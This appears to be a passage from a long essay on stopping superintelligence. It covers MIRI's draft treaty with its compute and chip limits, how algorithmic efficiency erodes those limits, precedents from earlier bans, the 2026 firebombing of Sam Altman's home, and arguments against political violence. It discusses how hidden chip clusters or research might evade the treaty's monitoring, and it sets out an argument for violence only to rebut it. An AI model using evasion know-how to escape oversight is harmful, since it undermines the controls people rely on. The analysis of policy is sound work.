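The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published *Creating Friendly AI* under an earlier name, has since produced a detailed plan for the kind of halt that Yudkowsky once thought impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries in preventing superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

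The plan relies on how few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these sites could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain, so inspectors would have more factories to watch. The same factories also make some smartphone chips, but AI chips have much more fast memory and special components for the arithmetic that AI needs, so inspectors could easily tell the two apart and the plan passes Joy's test here.

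Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a supervised facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud computing customers do now. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, because they are large and use a lot of electricity, and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000, and say that detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is therefore well below what they are confident inspectors could detect.

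Within the supervised facilities, the draft mainly restricts the training of new systems. Its limits are based on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers could not exceed 10²⁴ operations, would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could carry out smaller runs without restriction. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at half speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

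The draft's ceiling is low enough to prohibit repeating training runs that companies have already done. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. But people could keep using finished systems, including the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the treaty came into force. The coalition could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe.

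Leaving finished systems alone makes sense only if those systems can't do much to bring superintelligence closer themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems could not obviously do so. AI has become much better at research since then, so that judgement is less secure. Scher and colleagues also warned that once a system can do this, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. A government that waits may therefore need a broader ban.

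The draft also restricts research, since developers could otherwise improve their methods and keep making more capable systems within the limit on computing power. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and better AI chips, but not applied research such as drug discovery. Governments could plausibly keep track of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, but not the millions of people who know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

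Penalties for countries that break the rules begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project. Whether force is ever justified is a separate moral question.

This treaty would not require anyone to give up a laptop, but it would still affect ordinary computing. Its drafters admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. Members would need authorisation to sell even ordinary advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, so people in a country that refused to join might struggle to buy new phones. Limits on research into chip manufacturing could also slow improvements in other computers, even for people in member countries, because the factories and techniques overlap.

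### How long could the ban stay narrow?

A narrow ban might have to widen over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. They write that if this trend continues, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think doing so would be undesirable even if it were possible.

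The limit on unsupervised chips would be the first to need tightening. To keep giving the same protection, it would have to fall by a factor of three each year, from 16 H100s to about five, then to fewer than two, and after three years to less than one chip.

A worked example shows how long it might take for the problem to reach one processor. Suppose that training a system with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of the rated speed of an H100, completes about 3.2 × 10²¹ in a year. It would therefore need about 32,000 years. Now suppose that better algorithms divide the number of operations by *r* every year. After *t* years they have divided it by *r* multiplied by itself *t* times, and the processor can finish the training within a year once

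*r*ᵗ = 32,000, or *t* = log 32,000 ÷ log *r*

If *r* is 3, *t* is about 9.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for faster rates and for the 16 H100s that anyone could own without supervision. Today, those chips would need about 200 years to do the training at half speed.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Until one processor can do the training in a year | Until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
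|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 5.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

Only the factor of three comes from the estimate by Ho and his co-authors. The other rates are hypothetical, for readers who suspect that the estimate is too low. Progress can come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

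Changing some of the assumptions affects the result less than one might expect. If the dangerous ability took a thousand times as many operations, the wait would be only 6.3 years longer at the slowest rate in the table. A thousand processors working together perfectly would cut the wait from 9.4 years to 3.1. In practice they would lose a lot of time exchanging data over home internet connections, and the draft treaty prohibits research into ways around that. The example also assumes that processors don't get faster. If they did, the gap would close sooner.

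These gains are much less certain to carry over to small computers. The factor of three is a trend in the number of operations, and a home computer may lack the memory to carry them out on a large model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. Some improvements may also help only in very large training runs, in which case the average overstates progress on small ones. A downward trend in large data centres is no substitute for direct evidence, which would be a leading system trained from scratch on a home computer.

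There is still reason to think that much more efficient training is possible. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's AI systems do. Berglas made a similar argument from genetics. He roughly estimated that the genetic difference that makes us cleverer than chimpanzees might fit into 0.01 megabytes, so a few good ideas could be enough to produce machine intelligence. These arguments show that efficient methods probably exist, but not that anybody is about to find them.

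The threefold yearly improvement comes from researchers, who test their ideas on large numbers of chips, and the draft treaty would stop much of this work. If improvement slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, the single processor would need about 40 years to catch up, and at a factor of 1.1 it would need almost 110.

Restricting computers but not research achieves surprisingly little. A 1990 desktop of the kind Berglas wanted to keep might manage 10 million operations a second. By the same calculation, after about 24 years of algorithms improving threefold annually, it could do the training in a year. This is absurd if taken literally, because no modern AI would fit into its single megabyte of memory, and algorithms can't keep improving at that rate forever. But on these assumptions, destroying every modern computer would delay the training by less than 15 years compared with leaving them alone.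 Slowing research so that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year would delay it by about 30 years without taking away anyone's computer.

So the worry about algorithms is mostly a reason to restrict AI research, and becomes a reason to restrict computers only if restricting research fails. Even if the research ban eventually fails, it may have lasted long enough. The risk of extinction is a reason to halt development until somebody knows how to control a superintelligence, which might take only a few decades. Hoel's objection to human-like machines applies indefinitely. Someone who wants to prevent general AI permanently needs a ban that holds even after the necessary knowledge has spread and the hardware has become cheap, and will find it much harder to avoid premise 3.

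### Bans on other technologies

Governments have often banned one use of a technology and left the rest alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and countries still run nuclear power stations. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, which shows that states will let foreigners inspect valuable facilities if the danger is great enough. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. The world has so far survived these four additional nuclear powers, but if the extinction case is right, it would not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. AI may also be harder to control because, as Joy argued in Wired, uranium and plutonium need mining or refining, whereas anyone can copy an idea. The chips used for AI have to be manufactured, but the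 algorithms can be copied.

Joy's favourite precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Likewise, AI models cost a great deal to train and very little to copy. International agreements banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, and research in biology and chemistry continued. The comparison fails on commercial incentives, because biological weapons never had a large civilian market, while companies expect to earn fortunes from AI. The 1972 agreement was also easy to cheat on, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

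Human cloning seems closer to AI, since it has civilian uses and many people object to it on principle. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the resemblance is misleading. Opponents of cloning want to stop it from becoming common enough to change society, and they can succeed even if a secret laboratory clones somebody. He called AI "catalytic", meaning that its opponents have to stop anyone from ever developing it. His argument is convincing for superintelligence but not for every objection to AI. Leo XIV's concern about jobs, for example, applies to widespread use, so keeping AI rare and expensive would largely address it.

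The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the ones in most refrigerators. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of how a treaty can bind private industry, because the US Congress changed the country's clean air law to carry it out. It is also a counterexample to Kaczynski, since people gave up the harmful component and kept their refrigerators. But manufacturers had other chemicals that did the same job. Specialised AI could replace general AI for some purposes, such as reading medical scans, but a company that wants a machine able to do any office job has no harmless substitute. Scientists can also measure the banned gases in the air, whoever releases them, but they can't detect a secret training run that way.

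For anyone who hopes to restrict AI algorithms for decades, encryption software is a less encouraging precedent than nuclear technology. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption techniques as military goods and used export rules to hold back their development and use by private companies. Almost every phone now uses encryption.

These bans were violated, some of them badly, but making them broader would not have helped much. North Korea was unwilling to give up nuclear weapons, so it would hardly have agreed to a ban on all physics research. Similarly, a country that refuses to register its largest data centres will also refuse to hand over its computers, and it will have many more allies in refusing. Widening a ban helps when inspectors can't tell dangerous work from harmless work, but it usually makes things worse when the problem is that someone won't cooperate.

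### From slowing down to abolition

The mildest measures of 2026 came from the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had paused some of their training for a few weeks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress, first within the industry and then between countries. None of these measures would require anyone to switch off an existing product or give up a computer.

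Pauses like these can give engineers time to fix a particular fault, but they do little about the longer-term problem in the worked example. Unless a slowdown also covers research on algorithms, the computing power needed for a given ability still falls to about a third each year, bringing it closer to what an ordinary computer can provide. Competitors may also overtake a company or country that slows down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

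A more disruptive proposal can do less to prevent superintelligence. Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centres would greatly affect the construction industry, but by itself it would not stop a company from training a more capable system in a data centre it already owned. The MIRI treaty would allow new supervised data centres but limit what anyone could train in them.

Scher and colleagues considered going further than the treaty by shutting down the production of AI chips and destroying the existing ones. A country that wanted to build a superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. They decided against this because they think inspectors can track the chips, and because the chips have good uses. Destroying the chips would close many data centres, and people would lose most of the AI services they now use, but their laptops would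 still work. Ordinary people would have to give up their computers only under something like Berglas's plan, which would have given them slower ones in exchange.

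## Must someone who accepts the case take extreme action?

Most critics of advanced AI can't make treaties themselves, because only governments can. Some of their opponents argue that anyone who truly expected AI companies to kill every person on Earth would be attacking those companies, so critics who only write articles and protest can't believe their own case.

In 2026 a writer on AI safety set out the reasoning behind this charge, as it had come up in a conversation with a friend. Continuing the numbering of the earlier arguments, it runs:

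8. Somebody will build superintelligence.
9. If somebody builds it, the result will almost certainly be terrible for humanity.
10. You should do everything you can to prevent whatever would be terrible for humanity.
11. Political violence stops things, because it makes the public take a problem seriously and frightens the people who are causing it.
12. So people who believe 8 and 9 should resort to political violence.

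The friend was not recommending violence. He found the conclusion so frightening that he rejected premise 8 and insisted superintelligence must be impossible. People who accuse the critics of insincerity rely on the same steps, but infer that the critics don't believe premises 8 and 9.

Premise 8 has to mean that somebody will build superintelligence unless others prevent it. If it meant that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, violence couldn't stop it either. Premise 11 is a doubtful claim about politics, but premise 10 is the weakest step, even though it sounds like common decency.

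### "Everything you can"

Taken literally, premise 10 requires things that nobody accepts. A doctor who expects a new virus to be terrible for humanity should warn people and help find a vaccine, but she should not kidnap the health minister's children to make him close the airports, even though she could.

People also can't take every action available to them, because some actions rule out others. Someone in prison for arson can't brief a legislator, and the legislator may no longer be willing to meet that person's friends. "Everything you can" therefore has to mean something like the best available combination of actions. Premise 11 shows at most that violence sometimes has an effect, which is also true of strikes, lawsuits and letters. That isn't enough to show that violence belongs in the best combination.

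Most people who agree with premise 10 probably understand it as "everything you reasonably and decently can". That reading is much more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. The argument would also have to show that violence is reasonable and decent, which is the point in dispute.

A critic of AI can therefore reject the conclusion on three grounds: violence would not work, it is wrong in itself, or there is a limit to what morality demands of anyone. A critic who relies only on the first has to reconsider if the facts change, while the second applies whether or not violence would work. The third shows that nobody is required to take extreme action, but it leaves open whether someone may choose to.

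Any of these beliefs would explain how a person can sincerely expect a catastrophe and still harm nobody. Even a critic who held none of them might be timid rather than dishonest, just as doctors who smoke may still believe that smoking causes cancer.

### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, starting a small fire on a gate. Nobody was hurt, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who allegedly went on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. He pleaded not guilty. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August and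 that the man's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

The authorities say that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". In it, he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example and "show that I am fully sincere in my message". If he did write this, he shared an assumption with the people who accuse peaceful critics of pretending, which is that people prove their sincerity through violence. An attack may show that the attacker feels strongly or is ill, but it is not evidence that he is right about AI.

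A pseudonymous reader of the Human Progress newsletter also questioned the movement's motives. He asked what would look different if its members mainly wanted status, funding and influence, since they would still predict catastrophe, hold conferences and call for global regulation. He granted that this behaviour doesn't prove bad faith. The question is fair, but people who honestly feared extinction would also hold conferences and call for regulation, so the behaviour is poor evidence for either explanation. He also wrote that sincerity is not a moral defence, which is another reason not to use violence, such as a firebombing, to prove one's sincerity.

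### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky replied to the charge in an essay soon after the attack. He argued mainly that private violence could not prevent extinction, however desperate or certain the attacker was. He asked how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answered that it doesn't matter how sure you are, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

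He compares AI with causes in which partial success counts. If campaigners stop one coal-fired power station, the world ends up slightly cooler than it otherwise would. If opponents of abortion get it banned in their own state, there may be a thousand fewer abortions a year, which they would consider a solid achievement. In both cases, the results are roughly proportional to the effort. But he argues that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because we would "end up 100% dead after slightly more time".

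He adds that the extra time would be less than 5 per cent, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and progress depends on the square root of the number of researchers. Losing 5 per cent of them would slow the work by about 2.5 per cent and delay superintelligence by about three months. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the delay would be about six months.

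Even that assumes nobody fills the gap, and Yudkowsky thinks somebody would. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to buy. No single researcher is essential either. They are all working on the same problem, and if one of them died before making the next discovery, somebody else would make another a few months later.

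An effective ban would therefore have to apply everywhere. Yudkowsky thinks that a product which endangers only willing customers is a matter for them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make their own rules. But he thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet requires a treaty. When supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added limits on chip exports to the proposal.

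Yudkowsky accepts that a law against building superintelligence would involve force, and he still defends airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. He argues that saying so in advance makes war less likely, since wars have often started because a government failed to foresee how others would respond. But he sees a large moral difference between lawful force and private violence, because people can predict lawful force and avoid it. It comes from a few sources, such as a country, a state and a city, whose rules even a fairly dim person can learn. People who pay their taxes, for example, know they won't be arrested for not paying them. Yudkowsky accepts that laws can be terribly unjust, but holds that people living under a bad law are still better off if they know how to stay out of trouble. He wants Altman to be bound by a law against building superintelligence and to have nothing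 to fear if he obeys it.

A firebomb at night is neither predictable nor avoidable, and it also frightens people who have nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky says such violence hurts the cause, and that some people who want faster AI progress have publicly taunted AI's critics for not being violent. He tells young supporters that the people taunting them would be afraid of violence if it really slowed AI down.

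### Would it really achieve nothing?

The writer who reported the friend's argument agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but disliked his puppy analogy. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but researchers do build AI, so a person tempted by violence won't recognise his own reasoning in it. The writer also judged that violence on a much larger scale would be harder to bring about than a worldwide ban, because conspirators would have to coordinate in secret and all at once, while supporters of a ban can work openly and start with smaller laws.

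Some of the essay's readers thought Yudkowsky had overstated the futility of partial measures. One pointed out that an action can achieve less than peaceful action would and still achieve something. This distinction matters for lawful measures. Suppose governments have a 10 per cent chance each year of agreeing on a ban. If a company's voluntary closure delayed superintelligence by three months, governments would have an extra 2 to 3 per cent chance of agreeing on one in time, which is a lot if everyone's life depends on it.

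So the case against violence has to include the damage that violence does, because it can't rest on the claim that delay has no value. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an online article written for people who judge actions by their consequences, lists many kinds of damage. Companies would cite security as a reason to hide their research and cancel outside audits. Governments would make decisions about AI in private. China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably stop talking to anyone linked to the violence, and the most cautious researchers might leave the field. The article warns that a desperate situation can still get worse, since a rise in the risk of extinction from 98 to 99 per cent would halve the chance of survival.

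A reader of the article doubted one of these predictions. He expected any violent group to be separate from the main movement, and thought that radical environmentalists had done little harm to ordinary climate campaigners. But a few acts of arson and sabotage were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into common use. Another reader noted that people who favour violence are unlikely to point out the article's mistakes. The article's author admitted leaving out the best opposing case, for fear that others would quote it out of context. The omission was probably wise, but it makes agreement among people who write about this weaker evidence than it looks.

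Other objections concern Yudkowsky's contrast between lawful and private force. One reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules the king was breaking, not because of its official standing. States can also be capricious, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. This is a good objection to equating "lawful" with "predictable", but it doesn't justify a lone attack, because the attacker follows no rules that his victim could have learned and obeyed.

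Others mentioned revolutions that succeeded, including the American and the Russian. Yudkowsky's claim that violence fails was mainly about states with functioning police, and a defender replied that Russia in 1917 was not one. The goal also differs, because revolutionaries need to take power in one country, and by Yudkowsky's own argument that would not stop superintelligence.

One reader asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act because technology companies have too much influence over them. Another noted that governments began to control nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, so hard work may not be enough without a disaster first. Both are reasons to fear that lawful action will fail, but they don't make violence any more likely to succeed.

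### Evidence from other movements

Yudkowsky also wrote that, according to the statistics, nonviolent movements are more likely to achieve their goals. The best-known figures come from a 2008 article in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. One of their main explanations is that far more people will join a peaceful campaign than an armed one.

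Chenoweth reported in 2020 that both nonviolent and violent revolutions had become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Nonviolent revolutions had gone from being about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely, although most of them now failed.

These comparisons are observational, so some of the difference may be due to the opponent rather than the tactics. People may take up arms because their government has already crushed peaceful protest, and such a government is hard to defeat by any method. Critics such as the political scientist Alexei Anisin have objected that the nonviolent group includes campaigns whose supporters rioted. Some researchers have found that protests do better with a violent fringe. Part of the disagreement may come from different measures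 of success, since a riot can bring a cause more newspaper coverage but lose it votes.

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses which tactics. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results, from 4,598 participants in all, in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of earlier studies. In a typical experiment, people read a news report about a real or invented protest, and the researchers then measured how favourable they were to the protesters' cause. The summary uses a quantity called *d*, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the usual spread of scores within a group:

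*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

For nonviolence, *d* was 0.25, a small to moderate benefit. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read about a nonviolent protest was more supportive than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. For violence, *d* was −0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). That range includes a small loss of support, no effect and a small gain. These experiments therefore give good evidence that nonviolence increases support, but hardly any that violence reduces it.

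A sceptical reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that even this evidence is biased, because successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent, which a short experiment can't reproduce, and because few academics want to publish a paper saying that violent protest works. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, and the absence of such papers isn't evidence that violence works. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review of this research, reports 90 per cent confidence that protests work in certain contexts, but finds it unclear how far the results generalise.

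These studies are especially hard to apply to AI. Most of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied sought to change who ruled one country, while a ban on superintelligence needs several rival governments to agree on a technical policy. The violent campaigns they studied were mostly armed conflicts, not attacks by one person. Orazani and colleagues measured what people thought after reading about a protest, not whether any government changed a law. We can't use this research to predict how likely a campaign against AI is to succeed, or exactly how much an attack would harm it. Someone who wants to hurt people for a cause needs strong evidence that it would help, and these studies don't provide it.

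### How much can morality demand?

Many people think that throwing a firebomb at a family's home is wrong whatever it achieves, so they would find it odd to settle the question with a meta-analysis. After the attack, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate about AI, according to the Associated Press. A moral constraint against private violence can forbid a citizen to attack an executive while still allowing police to arrest one who breaks the law. It is harder to say whether such a constraint would hold if violence worked, and Yudkowsky's argument that violence is futile doesn't settle that.

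Extreme action can be nonviolent, such as giving away most of your income, leaving a career you love, or going on hunger strike outside an AI company's office. People who accept the extinction case may wonder whether they have to do such things. The usual reassurance that nobody has to be a saint is less comforting when everyone's life is at stake.

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument for a demanding morality in his 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He argued that if you walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. His general principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. Suppose your efforts have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing eight billion deaths. That is equivalent, on average, to saving 8,000 lives,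 and very few careers are of comparable importance.

Even this principle differs from premise 10, because Singer explained that a comparable sacrifice can include causing something else comparably bad or doing something wrong in itself. The principle could require you to give away your savings, but you couldn't use it to justify attacking someone without first settling whether the attack is wrong.

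Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), tried to limit what morality can require by arguing that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. This works well for everyday demands but not for extinction. Even if you may count your own life as much as the lives of a hundred strangers, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people outweighs it, because that chance is worth 8,000 lives on average. The limit would excuse you from acting only if your chance of success were much smaller, such as one in a trillion, where your efforts would save less than a hundredth of a life on average.

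Liam Murphy proposed a different limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). On his view, you have to do only as much as would be required of you if everyone else did their share. If millions of people who fear superintelligence each wrote to their representatives and gave a little money, nobody would need to ruin themselves, so nobody is obliged to ruin themselves now to make up for those who don't act. But if two children are drowning, and the other person at the pond walks away after you have pulled one out, most people think you should go back for the second, although you have done your share.

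It is therefore hard to rule out that someone who accepts the extinction case should do a great deal, perhaps much more than most people who accept it are doing. That would be uncomfortable for them, but it isn't the conclusion their accusers want, because all these demands concern what people should give up themselves. Being ready to die for a cause doesn't give someone the right to risk the lives of a security guard and a toddler.

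### Do extinction claims encourage attacks?

Others accept that AI's critics are sincere and mostly peaceful, but blame them for violence by people who listen to them. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Some of the critics' opponents went further and called criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely without calling for it.

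Telling many people that a few companies may kill everyone probably does raise the chance that one listener attacks a company. But the same is true of many serious accusations, including accurate ones. People have bombed abortion clinics because they believed the staff were killing children, and most of us still think opponents of abortion may say what they believe. Yudkowsky argues that speech about important matters should not depend on what a madman might do with it, and that a movement's leaders can only keep asking their followers to behave. Some critics have done more than ask. One had phoned AI companies' security teams the year before, after a former activist who had hinted at violence disappeared.

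Yudkowsky accepts that society has good reason to penalise a movement that appears to gain from violence, even when its leaders disown the violence. Otherwise, leaders could send out assassins and then condemn them. But penalising a movement for a lone attacker whom everyone in it has condemned gives its enemies a reason to provoke more attacks. Critics have a duty to the public to describe their evidence accurately, say how uncertain they are, and reject violence without any hint of approval.

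How people might react is a reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about AI. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and then notice that somebody could use this belief to justify violence. Your estimate should still be 10 per cent, because somebody could use the belief that way whether it was true or false.

The friend who declared superintelligence impossible could reasonably reject one of his premises if he was sure that the conclusion was false. But he had far less reason to believe the premise he kept, that you should do everything you can, than the one he gave up, about what engineers can build. If a dam above a town is cracking, a frightened resident might treat that as a reason to shoot the man who built it. The neighbours should stop him, and then someone should inspect the dam.

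## Is an action moral only if it improves the world?

Yudkowsky argued against private violence mainly because it would not prevent extinction. The consequentialist objection to a crusade against computing has the same form. Premise 5 generalizes it into the effectiveness test, under which an action is moral only if it improves the world.

The rule doesn't specify what the improved world should be better than. A nurse working through an epidemic may see more patients die this week than last week, however well she does her job. It would be unfair to compare this week with last week. The sensible comparison is with what would have happened if she had stayed at home. Stated precisely, then, an action passes the test only if

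value of the world with the action − value of the world without it > 0

Nobody observes both of these worlds. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that this is a worse problem for consequentialism than our ignorance of the future. If you decide not to toss a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed, and the results of a campaign that nobody ran would have depended on many things as chancy as a coin toss. We can still say that the coin had an even chance of landing heads, which is a reason to state the test in terms of probabilities.

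People also mean different things when they say that an action didn't work. Suppose your neighbour sees a fire in your kitchen. If she throws a bucket of water on it after the roof has gone, she changes nothing. If she throws the water on burning oil, she spreads the fire. If she aims an extinguisher properly and it jams, you still lose the house, but she made a reasonable attempt. The first and third attempts have the same result, but only in the third did she have reason to expect success. Someone who says only that a crusade against computing would fail could mean any of these three kinds of failure.

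### The case for judging by results

Consequentialists have a strong case for caring about results, because good intentions alone don't help people. If a donor sends a food parcel to the wrong address, the family it was meant for still goes hungry. Well-meant actions can also do harm. American "Scared Straight" programmes took teenagers into prisons to put them off crime by showing them life inside. The criminologist Anthony Petrosino and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of the programmes and found that the teenagers who went were more likely to offend afterwards than those who did not.

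A failure that harms nobody directly can still leave people worse off than they could have been. If twenty people spend five years campaigning for a law that no legislator will ever introduce, they use up a hundred years of work that could have gone into a more modest law, or into teaching children to read. The people who would have benefited miss out, usually without knowing it. A consequentialist may add that a campaigner who knows all this, but carries on because it makes him feel he is on the right side, is putting his own conscience ahead of the people he wants to protect.

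This is a good argument for caring whether our efforts work, but it doesn't show that everyone whose efforts fail has done something wrong. Your neighbour cared about results and chose the best tool within reach, so we could criticise her only if she should have known the extinguisher would jam.

### Actual and expected consequences

Consequentialists disagree about whether bad luck can make an action wrong. G. E. Moore, in *Ethics* (1912), held that an action is right only if no alternative would in fact have had better consequences. He accepted that a person could therefore choose carefully, on the best evidence, and still act wrongly, but he thought such a person might not deserve blame.

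In a 1973 essay on utilitarianism, J. J. C. Smart called an action "right" if it in fact has the best results, and "rational" if it is likely to have them on the available evidence. He imagined a man who saves a drowning stranger from a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, then finds that the stranger is Hitler. By Smart's definitions, the rescue was rational but not right, and we should still praise the man because we want people to rescue strangers.

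In a 1984 article, Peter Railton also defined right action by its actual results, a view he called objective consequentialism. He argued that this leaves open how people should make decisions. A driver who tried to work out the consequences of braking would often brake too late, so good consequences may depend on not thinking about them. Railton wrote that "it becomes an empirical question" which decision methods people should use, and when (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*).

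*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives an example that is hard for this view to handle. Jill, a doctor, has to choose between three drugs for her patient, John. Drug A would relieve his condition but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. The table gives each result an invented value.

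| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

For drug B, the expected value is half of 100 plus half of −1,000, which is −450. Jill should obviously prescribe drug A. But in each column another drug does better than A, so she knows that A will not have the best actual consequences. If she tried to give John the drug that was actually best, she would have to guess between B and C, with an even chance of killing him.

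A follower of Moore can say that Jill acts wrongly in prescribing A but deserves no blame. This is consistent, and people sometimes say in hindsight that they should have done something else. But it doesn't help Jill while she is deciding. Jackson wrote that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind" (quoted by Heydari Fard), and Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure. Premise 5 also has to guide action in this way, since its defenders use it to advise people against a crusade that hasn't happened. The test is therefore more plausible if it concerns expected consequences.

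That raises the problem of whose probabilities to use. On Heydari Fard's reading, Jackson relies on the agent's own beliefs, whether or not she ought to hold them. Firebombing could then have the highest expected value for someone who is sincerely but absurdly certain that one firebomb would end all AI research. Heydari Fard objects that even a rational estimate can be blameworthy. In her example, a woman's watch disappears from her desk, and she suspects the only African American in the room because of national crime figures. Her suspicion is probably not rational, because national figures are very poor evidence about six people in an office. But the example does show that we hold people responsible for how they form their beliefs as well as for how they act on them. It is better to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports, which would not excuse the firebomber.

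Fred Feldman doubts that judging actions by their expected rather than actual value makes consequentialism any more practical. Jackson's example lists the drugs, their possible effects and the odds. Someone planning a political campaign has to work out the alternatives, their possible effects and the odds herself, which may be harder than guessing which alternative will turn out best. Feldman is right that few people could do the full calculation. But a rough one can still reveal mistakes in an argument, such as treating a probable failure as a reason not to try.

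### A campaign that will probably fail

Consider a lawful campaign for a treaty against superintelligence. All the figures here are invented, and they measure value in arbitrary units, relative to not campaigning. The campaign has a 2 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 1,000. It has a 1 per cent chance of backfiring, for instance by driving AI research into secrecy, which would be worth −500. Whatever happens, it costs 5 in time and money. Its expected value is

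0.02 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−500) − 5 = 20 − 5 − 5 = +10

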